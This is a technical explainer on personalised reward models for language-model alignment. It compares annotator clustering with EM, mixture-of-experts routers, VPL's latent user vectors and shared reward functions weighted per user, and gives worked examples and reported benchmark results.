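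In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested what such experts learn by retraining MiCRo with five experts on Reddit posts and replies, labelled by readers' votes. Each post belonged to one of four broad categories (academic, professional, cooking or fiction), which they withheld from the model during training. For each expert, they took the 50 test prompts with the highest routing weight and counted how many belonged to the expert's main category. The average was 50%, and the experts' main categories covered fewer than half of the four. The router gave all five experts practically equal weight on every prompt. MiCRo's training encourages this with a penalty that pushes the weights towards equality to stop one expert from dominating.

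Wang and colleagues replaced that penalty with three others. The first pushes the router to concentrate its weight on a few experts for each prompt, the second pushes it to use all the experts equally across many prompts, and the third penalises experts whose reward gaps are correlated. In the resulting sparse mixture, the experts covered all four categories and the average rose to 85%. Overall accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 72.6% for MiCRo and 70.7% for a single reward model.

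Twenty experts trained on preference-700K specialised in kinds of prompt, such as competitive mathematics, summarising a text, legal advice and requests for help with something illegal. Better penalties won't make the experts correspond to groups of people, because the router has no information about who gave each label.

Routing weights show only which prompts an expert receives, so *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) selects an expert's typical examples by multiplying its routing weight by the size of its reward gap. In one model trained on Reddit data, an expert agreed with the whole model's choice on 93% of the examples selected this way, compared with 78% of those selected by routing weight alone. Descriptions based on these examples can cover how an expert judges responses as well as what it judges. Wang and colleagues note that the true hidden structure of preference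 data is unknown, and they decline to infer users' identities from the experts.

Experts that represent kinds of prompt could still help serve individuals if some blend of them matched what a person wants. In the first of the two papers, Wang and colleagues froze the experts they had trained on preference-700K and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of each of seven RPR attributes. Accuracy rose by 26 points to 72% for the sparse mixture and by 9 points to 53% for MiCRo. A single reward model scored 45% in this test, while Shen and colleagues reported 80% for one with the same starting model and training collection. The most likely reason for the difference is that Shen and colleagues put the criterion into the prompt at test time, so even a single model could use it.

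The sparse mixture's advantage is smaller in other tests. When Wang and colleagues trained on LMArena, it reached 79.2% after adaptation, and an ordinary mixture without the penalties reached 78.7%. They also tested five simulated users, each a different weighting of ten existing reward models. The sparse mixture reached 94.1% and MiCRo 92.6%, but a single reward model with no adaptation scored 92.4%.

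### Choosing the number of groups

Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of groups to the true value, which is unknown for real annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues, like Shen and colleagues, treat it as a setting to tune. Developers can compare settings by how well each annotator's assigned model predicts labels from that annotator that were held out of training. This is a better test than fit to the training labels, because a model with an extra group can always fit those at least as well.

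With too few groups, people with different preferences share a reward model. On RPR, Shen and colleagues found that one head or even five did clearly worse than ten. When annotators have answered some questions twice, a more direct sign of too few groups is that people in the same group disagree with each other more often than they change their own answers.

A model with too many groups learns near-duplicates. Three of MiCRo's ten heads on RPR had almost the same profile, with at least 90% accuracy on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy, and at most 35% on creativity and linguistic creativity. Shen and colleagues consider surplus heads fairly harmless, because the router tends to give them little weight and a developer can remove heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data. But they found that a router with more heads needs more labelled examples to adapt. Surplus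 groups do more harm in EM, where each one leaves the others with fewer annotators and therefore fewer training labels.

There may be no single best number of experts. Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 50 on preference-700K. Written descriptions of the experts matched their prompts best with 30 experts, but each expert's advantage over the others on its own prompts shrank steadily as the number increased from 10.

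### Starting points and arbitrary numbers

EM refines its starting point, so it can settle on a mediocre grouping that no small change would improve. The procedure from Chidambaram and colleagues starts with identical copies of one language model and equal group shares. Taken literally, this would never separate the annotators, because every copy gives each label the same probability, so every annotator belongs equally to every group and all the copies receive the same update. Something has to make the copies differ, such as random initial values in the layers being trained, and the final grouping may depend on those initial differences.

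A developer can check whether the learned groups are reliable by fitting the reward models from several random starts. If the runs predict held-out labels about equally well but group annotators differently, the developer has learned little about which annotators belong together.

Clustering people before fitting any rewards gives EM a better start. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) does this for people who compare items from one common list. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, and each person answers only a few, so clustering the raw answers works badly. The paper instead represents each person by every item's wins minus its losses, which leaves 100 much less noisy numbers. It also proves that a group's fitted scores stay close to the truth when a few of its members don't belong, so the first clustering only has to be roughly right.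 Among chat data, Community Alignment's fixed prompts come closest to a common list.

Runs also number their groups arbitrarily. Group 1 in one run may be group 2 in the next, because swapping the numbers doesn't change the fit. Wu and colleagues therefore count clustering errors only after choosing the numbering that makes the two groupings agree best. A developer who skips this step could compare two identical groupings of 60 people and wrongly conclude that all 60 had changed groups. The developer can recognize this error by checking whether the same people stay together while their group's number changes. Averaging "model 1" across several runs could also blend opposed groups into the compromise that the method was meant to avoid.

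### When large groups absorb small ones

Soft assignment needs more evidence to place an annotator in a small group than in a large one. If the likelihoods in the worked step are swapped, so that the annotator's labels favour the 20% group by 0.224 to 0.108, the weight in that group is still only 0.34. The annotator would need six labels in that pattern, instead of three, to get past one half. This weighting is correct if the group shares and reward models are accurate, but early in training they aren't. A small group's model has few labels to learn from, so it predicts its own members poorly, and their weight shifts towards the large group. The small group's share then falls, which makes its other members more likely to shift too. If the groups share most of one network, the small group's model can also use what the network learns from other groups' labels.

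In a mixture of experts, the extreme version of this is a router that sends every prompt to the same expert. Wang and colleagues show how to recognise it from two entropy measures, both scaled from 0 to 1. Entropy per prompt is low when the router picks one expert for each prompt. Overall entropy is high when the router uses all the experts about equally over many prompts. The table shows three of their training runs on the Reddit data, with different penalties. Its last column gives the average share of an expert's top prompts that belong to its main category.

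| Router's behaviour | Entropy per prompt | Overall entropy | Accuracy | Top prompts in main category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads every prompt evenly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 71.2% | 43% |
| Uses one expert for everything | 0.000 | 0.000 | 71.4% | 47% |
| Specialises | 0.200 | 0.986 | 69.6% | 86% |

The collapsed router has the highest accuracy of the three, so a developer who checked only accuracy would choose it. Wang and colleagues' remedy is a stronger penalty for unequal use. That makes sense when the router separates kinds of prompt, but it would work badly for groups of people, because their sizes differ. If two groups must be equal in size and the true minority is 5% of annotators, at least 90% of the "minority" group will come from the majority.

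For groups of people, developers can check accuracy for each annotator. The assigned model predicts the held-out labels of an absorbed group's members at or below chance, even though those members answer consistently when asked twice. A few low scores can come from sampling error alone. With 19 held-out labels per annotator, a model that was right 70% of the time for each of 1,500 annotators would still get fewer than half right for about 50 of them. More low scorers than sampling error would produce, or low scorers who agree with one another, suggest a missing group.

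## Inferring an annotator's preferences as a hidden variable

A mixture reward model gives everyone in a group the same rewards, and the developer has to choose the number of groups. In 2024, Poddar and colleagues introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which doesn't use groups. It describes each annotator by a vector z, an unobserved list of numbers that a neural network estimates from a few of that person's labels. Annotators can then be similar to any degree, and a new user gets a personal reward function after answering a handful of questions, without retraining.

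### The encoder and the objective

VPL trains two networks together. The encoder reads a set D of preference pairs with one annotator's labels and outputs a normal distribution q(z | D), which has a mean and a variance for each entry of z. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A ≻ B | x, z) = σ( r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z) ).

Because z is unknown, the probability of a person's labels is an average over all possible values of z, weighted by a prior p(z), which is the distribution that z is assumed to have across the population (typically a standard normal). Neural networks make this average impractical to compute, so Poddar and colleagues maximise

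average of log P(labels | z) over z drawn from q(z | D) − κ · KL( q(z | D) ‖ p(z) ),

which at κ = 1 is a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability.

The first term is high when the encoder's z lets the reward model predict the annotator's labels. The second term subtracts a penalty, weighted by κ, that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior. Without the penalty, the encoder could produce a very precise z from a single careless click. The penalty also keeps everyone's z in the same region as the prior. This matters if the developer later trains a policy that takes z as an input, because VPL samples z from the prior during that training.

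Suppose z is a single number and the reward gap on a new pair is 2z. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is σ(2) = 0.88 at z = 1 and σ(−2) = 0.12 at z = −1. If half the population has each value, the average prediction for an unknown annotator is 0.5.

If the annotator has already preferred A in another pair whose gap was also 2z, the probability that z = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the prediction for the new pair becomes 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79. A second label of the same kind raises the prediction to 0.87. With only two possible values of z, this is the same calculation as soft assignment in a mixture with two equal groups. VPL's encoder learns to approximate this calculation in one pass, including for values of z between those two.

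### Why reward scales drift

Labels never fix a reward's absolute level, so VPL's rewards can have a different level for each z. Poddar and colleagues illustrate the problem of scale with two states whose rewards are 100 and 50 for one z and 50 and 0 for another. The two pairs of rewards differ only in level, because the gap is 50 in both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that the labels do fix the scale, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices.

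The spread of the rewards can still differ between annotators for reasons unrelated to how much they care. An annotator who picks A over B 90% of the time gets a reward gap of 2.2, and one who picks A 99% of the time gets a gap of 4.6, though the second may only be more careful. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that labels depend only on the product of an annotator's reliability and the reward gap. It can compare the reliability of different annotators because they all share one reward function, but if each annotator has a personal reward function, the labels can't be used to separate the two factors. If an annotator always picks A, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the fitted gap depends on when training stops.

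Annotators with large rewards would then dominate the training of a policy that serves everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with an average of pairwise probabilities:

scaled reward of A at z = average of P(A ≻ B | z) over a fixed set of alternatives B.

This is a Borda count for one annotator, and it always lies between 0 and 1. If one annotator's rewards for three responses are 0, 1 and 2, comparing each response with the other two gives 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81. If another's are 0, 10 and 20, the results are 0, 0.50 and 1. The tenfold difference in spread shrinks to less than twofold. But the scores depend on the chosen alternatives, and a common range doesn't make one person's 0.8 worth the same as another's.

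In a simulated maze, policies trained on these scaled rewards reached the user's goal more often than policies trained on raw rewards or on rewards divided by their maximum. Dividing by the mean reward at each z worked very badly, perhaps because a reward with no fixed zero can have a mean close to zero.

### Choosing what to ask a new user

A developer can learn much more about z from some questions than from others. Poddar and colleagues look for the questions whose answers have the highest mutual information with z, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about z. The table gives the mutual information for four possible questions when z is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so one bit is enough to determine z.

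| Reward gap | Prefers A if z = 1 | Prefers A if z = −1 | Average | Information about z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4z | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |
| 2z | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

The answers to the first three questions are equally hard to predict, but the third is useless because everyone is indifferent. A developer who chose questions only for their unpredictable answers could ask many useless ones like the third.

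In practice, they sample many batches of two to eight questions, run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each batch, and keep the best batch. They do this once, after training, so every new user gets the same questionnaire. In the robot experiments, policies did as well with these questions as with twice as many random ones. One weakness is that the calculation treats all patterns of answers as equally likely. If nearly everybody answers a question the same way, half the weight still goes to an answer hardly anyone gives.

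*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions adaptively, selecting each one after seeing the previous answer. It uses a VPL-style encoder trained on answers to the World Values Survey from people in the US and UK. Each question is scored by how much information it gives about a person's answers to the other questions, rather than about z itself. Questioning stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score. On average, it stopped after 8 of 131 questions and achieved 94% of the improvement in accuracy gained from a person's full set of answers. On a second survey, it stopped after a quarter of the questions and achieved only 63% of the improvement.

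### The 2024 experiments

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four tasks in three robot simulators, using only simulated annotators. In the maze, each annotator preferred positions closer to a personal goal. In the second task, a robot arm moved a box to one of two places. In the other two, a household robot put a bowl in one of five locations and tidied kitchen objects by material or function. A pooled reward model sent the maze robot to the wrong goal, while VPL performed almost as well as a version that knew the user's true goal. VPL also beat the baselines when the maze had ten possible goals and when the bowl task had 100 users. In the two household tasks, the robot chose the option with the highest reward, so only the maze and box tasks tested policy training.

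The language experiments measured only how well reward models predicted labels. For the first dataset, Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two simulated users both liked birds best and rabbits least, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other preferred cats to dogs. The second dataset came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses on several attributes. Each simulated user was assigned one attribute and preferred the response that scored higher on it. The version with two user types used helpfulness and honesty, and the version with four added instruction following and truthfulness. The distributional reward model in the table predicts a spread of rewards across the population without using the annotator's identity.

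| Dataset and language model | Pooled | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two types, Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four types, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

Poddar and colleagues summarize the language results as an improvement of 10–25%. In the table, VPL leads the pooled model by 5 to 37 percentage points, depending mostly on how many of the test pairs are ones the users agreed on. For the two-type data, Poddar and colleagues removed every such pair. Each remaining pair had one label in each direction, so a model that ignored the annotator could do no better than 50%. On Pets, VPL leads by 37 points on the disputed pairs and by 5 on all pairs.

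The simulated users were also easy to identify. They came in two or four types and labelled without error, while z had 512 or 1,024 entries to describe them. For each prediction, the encoder received up to eight labels from a fixed list of 100 questions (16 with Llama 2). With a list that short, the encoder could learn which answers go with which user without learning to recognise helpfulness or honesty in an unfamiliar response.

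VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the labels shown to the encoder were wrong. When every user was of the same type, VPL scored 77.2% and the pooled model 77.0%, so the added complexity did not lower its score.

Real annotators are a harder test. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) measured VPL's accuracy at 55–58% on real users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Using a different method, Eldagla and colleagues recovered personal differences they had artificially added to PRISM but found no reliable benefit on the original labels.

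### When the reward model ignores z

VPL can suffer posterior collapse, in which the encoder's output stops depending on the annotator and the reward model learns to ignore it. VPL is then no better than a pooled reward model. In the example with two equally common values of z, knowing z lowers the expected loss on a pair by 0.32, from 0.69 to 0.37, but being certain of z adds a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. Each training example in the language experiments had only one pair to predict, so at κ = 1 the penalty would outweigh the benefit, and the best solution would be to ignore z.

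Poddar and colleagues set κ to 0.0001 for Pets and to zero for UltraFeedback. When κ is zero, z carries no penalty, but the encoder's variance is no longer a reliable measure of uncertainty, because any spread in z can only make the labels harder to fit.

Even a tiny κ doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) retrained VPL on Llama 3 models with κ between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. On four-type UltraFeedback data, VPL collapsed at every setting, and the smaller model scored 57.0%, against 57.1% for a pooled model. They suggest that noisy labels and complex text make z unstable during training, and that the reward model can already predict many labels from the prompt and response alone. Their test isn't an exact replication. Their pooled model scored 62% on the two-type data, so their version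 of that data probably kept pairs on which the types agree.

The simplest check is to count active units, the entries of z whose mean varies noticeably between annotators. A count of zero means the encoder has collapsed, but a high count doesn't prove that z is useful. In one of Kim and Kim's two-type runs, 91% of the units were active, yet VPL scored 62.7%, compared with 62.6% for the pooled model.

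A developer can test whether z is useful by replacing a person's z with a random draw from the prior, as Kim and Kim do, or with another person's z, as Xu and colleagues do. If the reward model predicts the labels just as well afterwards, it isn't using anything personal in z. In the World Values Survey experiment, using another respondent's z lowered accuracy by 8.7 points.

The most revealing test is to reverse every label that the encoder sees, so that the labels describe a person with the opposite preferences. In a healthy run on Pets, the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed the same, whereas in a collapsed run neither changed. The test can also detect a model that uses the examples but not the preferences in them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tried it on reward models that read a user's labelled pairs as text. On one dataset, including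 the pairs raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%, yet across all their tests, reversing the labels left 86% of the correct predictions unchanged. The models may have used other cues, such as which questions the user had asked before.

To fix this, Kim and Kim make the reversal test part of training. They add a penalty unless the model assigns opposite means and equal variances to a person and their imaginary opposite, and they let the distribution of z take more complex shapes than a normal distribution. Accuracy on the four-type data rose to 61.6% with the smaller model and from 57.1% to 62.2% with the larger one, but by only about one point on the two-type data. The penalty did little by itself. With the larger model, no units were active until they added the more flexible distribution. The penalty also relies on people who may not exist, since the opposite of a Pets user likes rabbits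 best and birds least.

### What z can mean

The individual entries of z have no fixed meaning. If the encoder outputs −z and the reward model reverses the sign, every prediction stays the same, and so does the penalty under a standard normal prior. When z has several entries, the same is true of any rotation that the reward model undoes. A developer therefore can't say that the third entry represents honesty just because VPL learned it. *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (2024) makes the general point that learning algorithms can fit the same data equally well with different hidden variables. Distances between annotators are also unreliable unless they stay similar across training runs, because a reward model can undo a stretching of z too.

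Such changes do not affect the predictions. A developer can say that z summarises whatever in a person's labelled pairs helps to predict that person's other labels. As with any model trained on people's labels, this need not be a value, and on data like PRISM it could even be the subjects people choose to write about.

Interpreting z requires evidence other than the labels. Xu and colleagues use z to adjust a language model's internal activations. The direction in which these adjustments varied most between people tracked religious belief, traditional morality and opposition to immigration. It also had a correlation of 0.49 with respondents' scores for loyalty, authority and purity on a moral questionnaire that had not been given to the system. People were spread smoothly along this direction, with no sign of clusters. However, the encoder's input was answers to direct questions about values,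 which are much easier to interpret than choices between two chatbot responses.

Two of VPL's creators, Wan and Jaques, later co-wrote *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which replaces the vector with a written summary of each user's preferences. A language model learns to write the summary, which the reward model takes as input. Users can check the summary for mistakes, which nobody can do with a list of 1,024 numbers.

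## Giving each annotator weights over shared reward functions

VPL's reward model can use the vector z in whatever way lowers its loss. A stricter kind of annotator-conditioned reward model lets an annotator's numbers do only one job, which is to weight a short list of reward functions that everybody shares. If the shared functions are φ₁ to φ_K and an annotator has the weights w₁ to w_K, that annotator's reward is

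r(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_K · φ_K(x, y).

The Bradley–Terry formula then applies as usual. Suppose one shared function scores A two points above B and a second scores it one point below. An annotator with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a reward gap of 1.4 and prefers A with probability 0.80. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the gap is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40. A mixture reward model is the special case in which each annotator puts a weight of 1 on one function and 0 on the rest.

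The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a person's missing ratings by assuming that a few dimensions explain most differences in taste. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that recommender systems have a fixed list of items, whereas the possible prompts and responses are practically endless. A neural network therefore has to compute the shared scores for any text it receives.

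### Fitting a new user

After training, the developer freezes the shared functions and finds the K weights that make a new user's few labels most likely. Because the shared scores are now fixed, this is an ordinary logistic regression, which can't get stuck in a mediocre solution as EM can. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends having far more shared parameters than personal ones, because training data are plentiful and each new user provides few labels. In the version of LoRe that Bose and colleagues tested, each shared function is a linear layer on an embedding (a list of 4,096 numbers that a frozen reward model computes for each response). Each extra function therefore adds 4,096 shared parameters but only one weight per person.

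The weights still need a limit, or they would keep growing whenever one shared function matched all of a user's answers. Some methods require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, while others penalise large weights.

### Learning the shared functions

LoRe takes the first approach. It learns the shared functions and the training annotators' weights together by minimising the sum of the annotators' average Bradley–Terry losses, so someone with 20 labels counts as much as someone with 200. This stops prolific annotators from dominating, but it doesn't protect a small group, which still has few annotators in the sum. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe beat VPL and other methods, but Eldagla and colleagues later traced its high accuracies to a preprocessing fault. Its main attraction is therefore its simplicity, since unlike VPL it needs no encoder.

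Learning the weights and the shared reward functions together is harder than fitting a new user's weights, because the reward multiplies one unknown by another. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that training from random starting points gave unstable results. Its method, PReF, shares reward functions as LoRe does but also allows negative personal weights. PReF starts with a table of labels that has a row for each annotator and a column for each preference pair. Singular value decomposition, which approximates a table with a few underlying patterns, supplies the starting values, and training then refines them with a penalty on large weights. Removing either these starting values or the penalty made results vary more between runs.

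The table is only useful if several people have labelled the same pairs, and PRISM's participants had not. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models play the participants and produce 50 labels per prompt. With 40 labels for each new user, more than six shared functions brought little further improvement. They also created Attributes, a dataset with 84 simulated users who each had two traits, such as preferring concise or informal answers.

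### Choosing questions that narrow the weights

PReF also chooses a new user's questions one at a time. It looks for the pair whose predicted reward gap could be furthest wrong, given the answers so far. Write Δ for the list of a pair's gaps on the K shared functions. The uncertainty about that pair is proportional to

√( Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ ), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) · ΔΔᵀ.

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability that the user prefers A, I is the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights.

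Suppose there are two shared functions and β is 1. The user has answered four questions in which only the first function separated the responses, by 2 points, and has twice chosen the response it scores higher. The best estimate of the first weight is 0, so every p is 0.5 and each question adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the first diagonal entry of H, bringing it to 5. Another question like these would have an uncertainty of √(4/5), or 0.89. A question in which only the second function separates the responses by 2 points would have an uncertainty of 2, so PReF selects that one. PReF can steer a language model to write two responses with roughly the required scores, so it doesn't have to find such a pair in an existing list.

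In tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. On Attributes, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85% after 5, 10 and 20 answers, while VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%. The paper describes these figures as win rates in one place and as ranking accuracy in another. VPL's encoder did about as well with five answers but gained nothing from the last ten, whereas PReF, which fits the weights directly, kept improving.

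Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices, and each volunteer then made 15 more choices between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version personalised for them. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the 420 test choices were independent, which suggests that the method worked much better for some volunteers than for others. The study didn't test answers personalised for a different volunteer, so some of the 67% could reflect changes that most people would have liked.

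### Blending prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the ideal point model, in which each person has an ideal point in some space and prefers responses closer to it. PAL learns a shared map into that space and a few shared prototypes, each the ideal point of an imaginary person. Each person again has their own non-negative weights, which sum to 1, and their ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes.

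In a space whose only dimension is length, with prototypes at 50 and 500 words, someone with equal weights has an ideal of 275 words. Two shared functions, one rewarding brevity and the other length, could not represent this person, because with equal weights the rewards would cancel out and leave no preference. With squared distances and a linear map, averaging the prototypes' rewards has the same effect as averaging their ideal points, so PAL still fits the general formula. A second version of PAL lets each prototype's preferences depend on the prompt.

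A blend of prototypes can't represent someone whose preferences fall outside their range. If someone prefers 20-word responses but the closest available blend gives its highest reward to 50-word responses, more labels from that person won't help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes over time.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a dataset of Reddit summaries in which the labels depended on length. A majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes and ten labels from each new user, PAL reached 91.6% accuracy on new users, against 92.8% on users it had trained on. A method without personalisation reached 55.4% on the new users. Like Chakraborty and colleagues' test with planted groups, this shows that the method can find a sharp division known to be there. On real people's choices between generated images,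 PAL beat earlier reward models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same rewards, so personalisation can't explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict labelling instructions had removed much of the disagreement from such datasets.

The PAL paper also proves that, in a linear version of PAL, the number of labels needed per person grows with the number of prototypes rather than the embedding size D. The result requires at least on the order of D² annotators. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, D² is nearly 17 million, while Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators. The theorem explains why pooling helps, but it guarantees little for datasets of current size.

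### Allowing for uncertainty about a person

With ten labels from a person, many sets of weights fit those labels about equally well, but the methods above keep only the best-fitting set. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines shared reward functions with an encoder like VPL's. The encoder gives each person a normal distribution, and variational reward factorization (VRF) learns a normal distribution in the same space for each shared reward function. The closer a person's distribution is to a function's, in both mean and spread, the more weight that function gets. VRF computes a new user's weights in one pass, without a regression.

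VRF also makes its predictions more cautious when the shared functions disagree. If m is the weighted average of their reward gaps on a pair and v is the weighted variance around that average, it replaces the gap m with

m / √(1 + πv/8).

Suppose two functions have equal weight and gaps of 4 and −2. Then m is 1 and v is 9, so the gap shrinks to 0.47 and the predicted probability falls from 0.73 to 0.62. This shrinkage is sensible if the equal weights are a guess. But v depends only on the weights and the gaps, so VRF would shrink the gap just as much for someone whose thousand labels had firmly established that they value both equally.

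Lee and colleagues retrained the earlier methods with one small language model. In the first column of the table, nearly every simulated user follows one of ten existing reward models. The other two columns use real annotators' labels. Each figure is the average of accuracy on users seen in training and accuracy on new users.

| | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
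| Pooled | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |

None of the personalised methods in the table beat the pooled model on the simulated users, although a weighted sum of ten reward functions describes those users exactly. The pooled model does well on them partly because each pair contains a user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and the ten reward models often agree on such pairs. PReF reached 94.4% on users from training but only 81.1% on new ones, so its shared functions were useful mainly for the users whose data trained them.

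VRF reached 95.3% on the simulated users, and 92.6% when trained without the cautious predictions. On real annotators, it led the pooled model by only about one to three points. It was also much better calibrated than the pooled model on PRISM, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often people made each choice. Lee and colleagues didn't soften the pooled model's predictions in the same way, so the better calibration may come more from general caution than from knowledge of individuals.

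### Signed and non-negative weights

LoRe, PAL and VRF all use non-negative weights. With only one shared function, weights that sum to 1 give everybody the same reward. Without that constraint, people can differ only in how strongly they hold the same preference. If the function scores length, a person with a weight of 2 likes long responses more strongly than a person with a weight of 0.5, but nobody can prefer short ones. A weight of −1 would represent a preference for short responses.

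Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 simulated users judging the same pool of responses. Each user liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and at least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. With one shared function, LoRe's non-negative weights gave an accuracy of 0.51, while a method with signed weights reached 0.89. LoRe also reached 0.89 with two functions, because the second could be the reverse of the first. One signed function can only divide people into two opposed groups, so its high score also means that most of the disagreement built into the simulation was along a single dimension.

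Requiring non-negative weights matters much less with more functions. In two dimensions, non-negative combinations of three directions 120 degrees apart can produce every other direction. In general, K + 1 suitable functions with non-negative weights can represent every ranking that K functions with signed weights can.

An advantage of non-negative weights is that if every shared function scores A above B, every possible user does too. With signed weights, a few careless labels can make a user's weight on factual accuracy negative, and the system will then reward errors for that user.

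### Why one shared function has no meaning by itself

It is tempting to inspect the shared functions one by one and call them "formality" or "detail". With unconstrained weights, this fails for the same reason as naming the entries of z. A developer can mix the functions without changing any prediction. Take two shared functions and define two new ones:

ψ₁ = φ₁ + φ₂ and ψ₂ = φ₁ − φ₂.

Let the new functions be ψ₁, the sum of the two old ones, and ψ₂, the first old one minus the second. An annotator with weights of 3 and 1 on the old functions then has weights of 2 and 1 on the new ones, and another annotator's weights of 1 and 3 become 2 and −1. Both annotators like both things in the old description, but in the new one they agree about the first thing and want opposite amounts of the second. Their labels can't be evidence for one description over the other, because both give every response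 the same reward.

Replacing the list of functions φ with Rφ and each person's weights w with (Rᵀ)⁻¹w also leaves every reward unchanged, for any invertible matrix R. Eldagla and colleagues note that a suitable R can give a single function any desired similarity to a named concept. A penalty on large weights discourages stretching but, as with z, can't rule out rotations.

Requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1 rules out some combinations of weights and shared functions, but does not always leave only one. If two people have weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), a developer can replace the shared functions φ₁ and φ₂ with more extreme ones, 1.5φ₁ − 0.5φ₂ and 1.5φ₂ − 0.5φ₁. The weights (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) then give the same rewards as before. Only people who put nearly all their weight on one function would limit how far the functions could move.

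A whole reward direction does not have this problem. In a linear model, adding up the shared functions with one person's weights gives that person's direction in the embedding space. This direction stays the same however the shared functions are mixed, and so does the direction for the population's average weights. These are the directions a developer can compare with named concepts.

A developer who still wants separate axes needs a rule for choosing them. Shenfeld and colleagues took principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and asked GPT-4 to name them. Some names, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely resembled traits they had planted. But these directions depend on whose labels and which responses are in the dataset, so a different sample could produce different axes.

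### Separate heads

The alternative is to give each annotator a separate reward head, which on the same embedding is a list of 4,096 weights. For 200 annotators, that means learning 819,200 weights. Eight shared functions with eight weights per person need 34,368 in total, and a new user adds only eight more. But a separate head can be any linear function of the embedding, while the shared design is limited to combinations of the eight functions. With as many shared functions as annotators, the two designs could represent the same rewards, since each function could be one person's head. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate model for each simulated user, each model needed about 25 times as much data from its user to match PReF.

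Some designs fall in between. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses LoRA, which keeps a network's original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In the paper's version, all annotators share one thin matrix and each has their own version of the other. The table applies the paper's formulas to 200 annotators, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8. Each figure includes the annotator's portion of whatever is shared. In the paper's bounds, the number of labels needed per annotator grows roughly in proportion to these figures.

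| What each annotator gets | Numbers to learn per annotator |
|---|---|
| A separate full matrix | 16,777,216 |
| Two separate thin matrices | 65,536 |
| One separate thin matrix, one shared | 32,932 |
| Eight weights over shared functions | 172 |

When the original matrix is square, sharing one thin matrix only halves the requirement. Reducing the personal part to a few weights saves much more.

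Sharing reward functions disadvantages people with unusual preferences. Suppose 95 annotators differ only in how much they like detail, and five differ only in how much they like humour, equally strongly. A single shared function fits the population best if it scores detail, because humour accounts for only 5% of the variation. The five then get rewards that ignore humour, however many labels they supply, whereas separate heads could eventually learn it. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound that includes a term for this problem, the distance between a person's true reward parameters and the closest ones that the shared structure allows, which more labels don't reduce.

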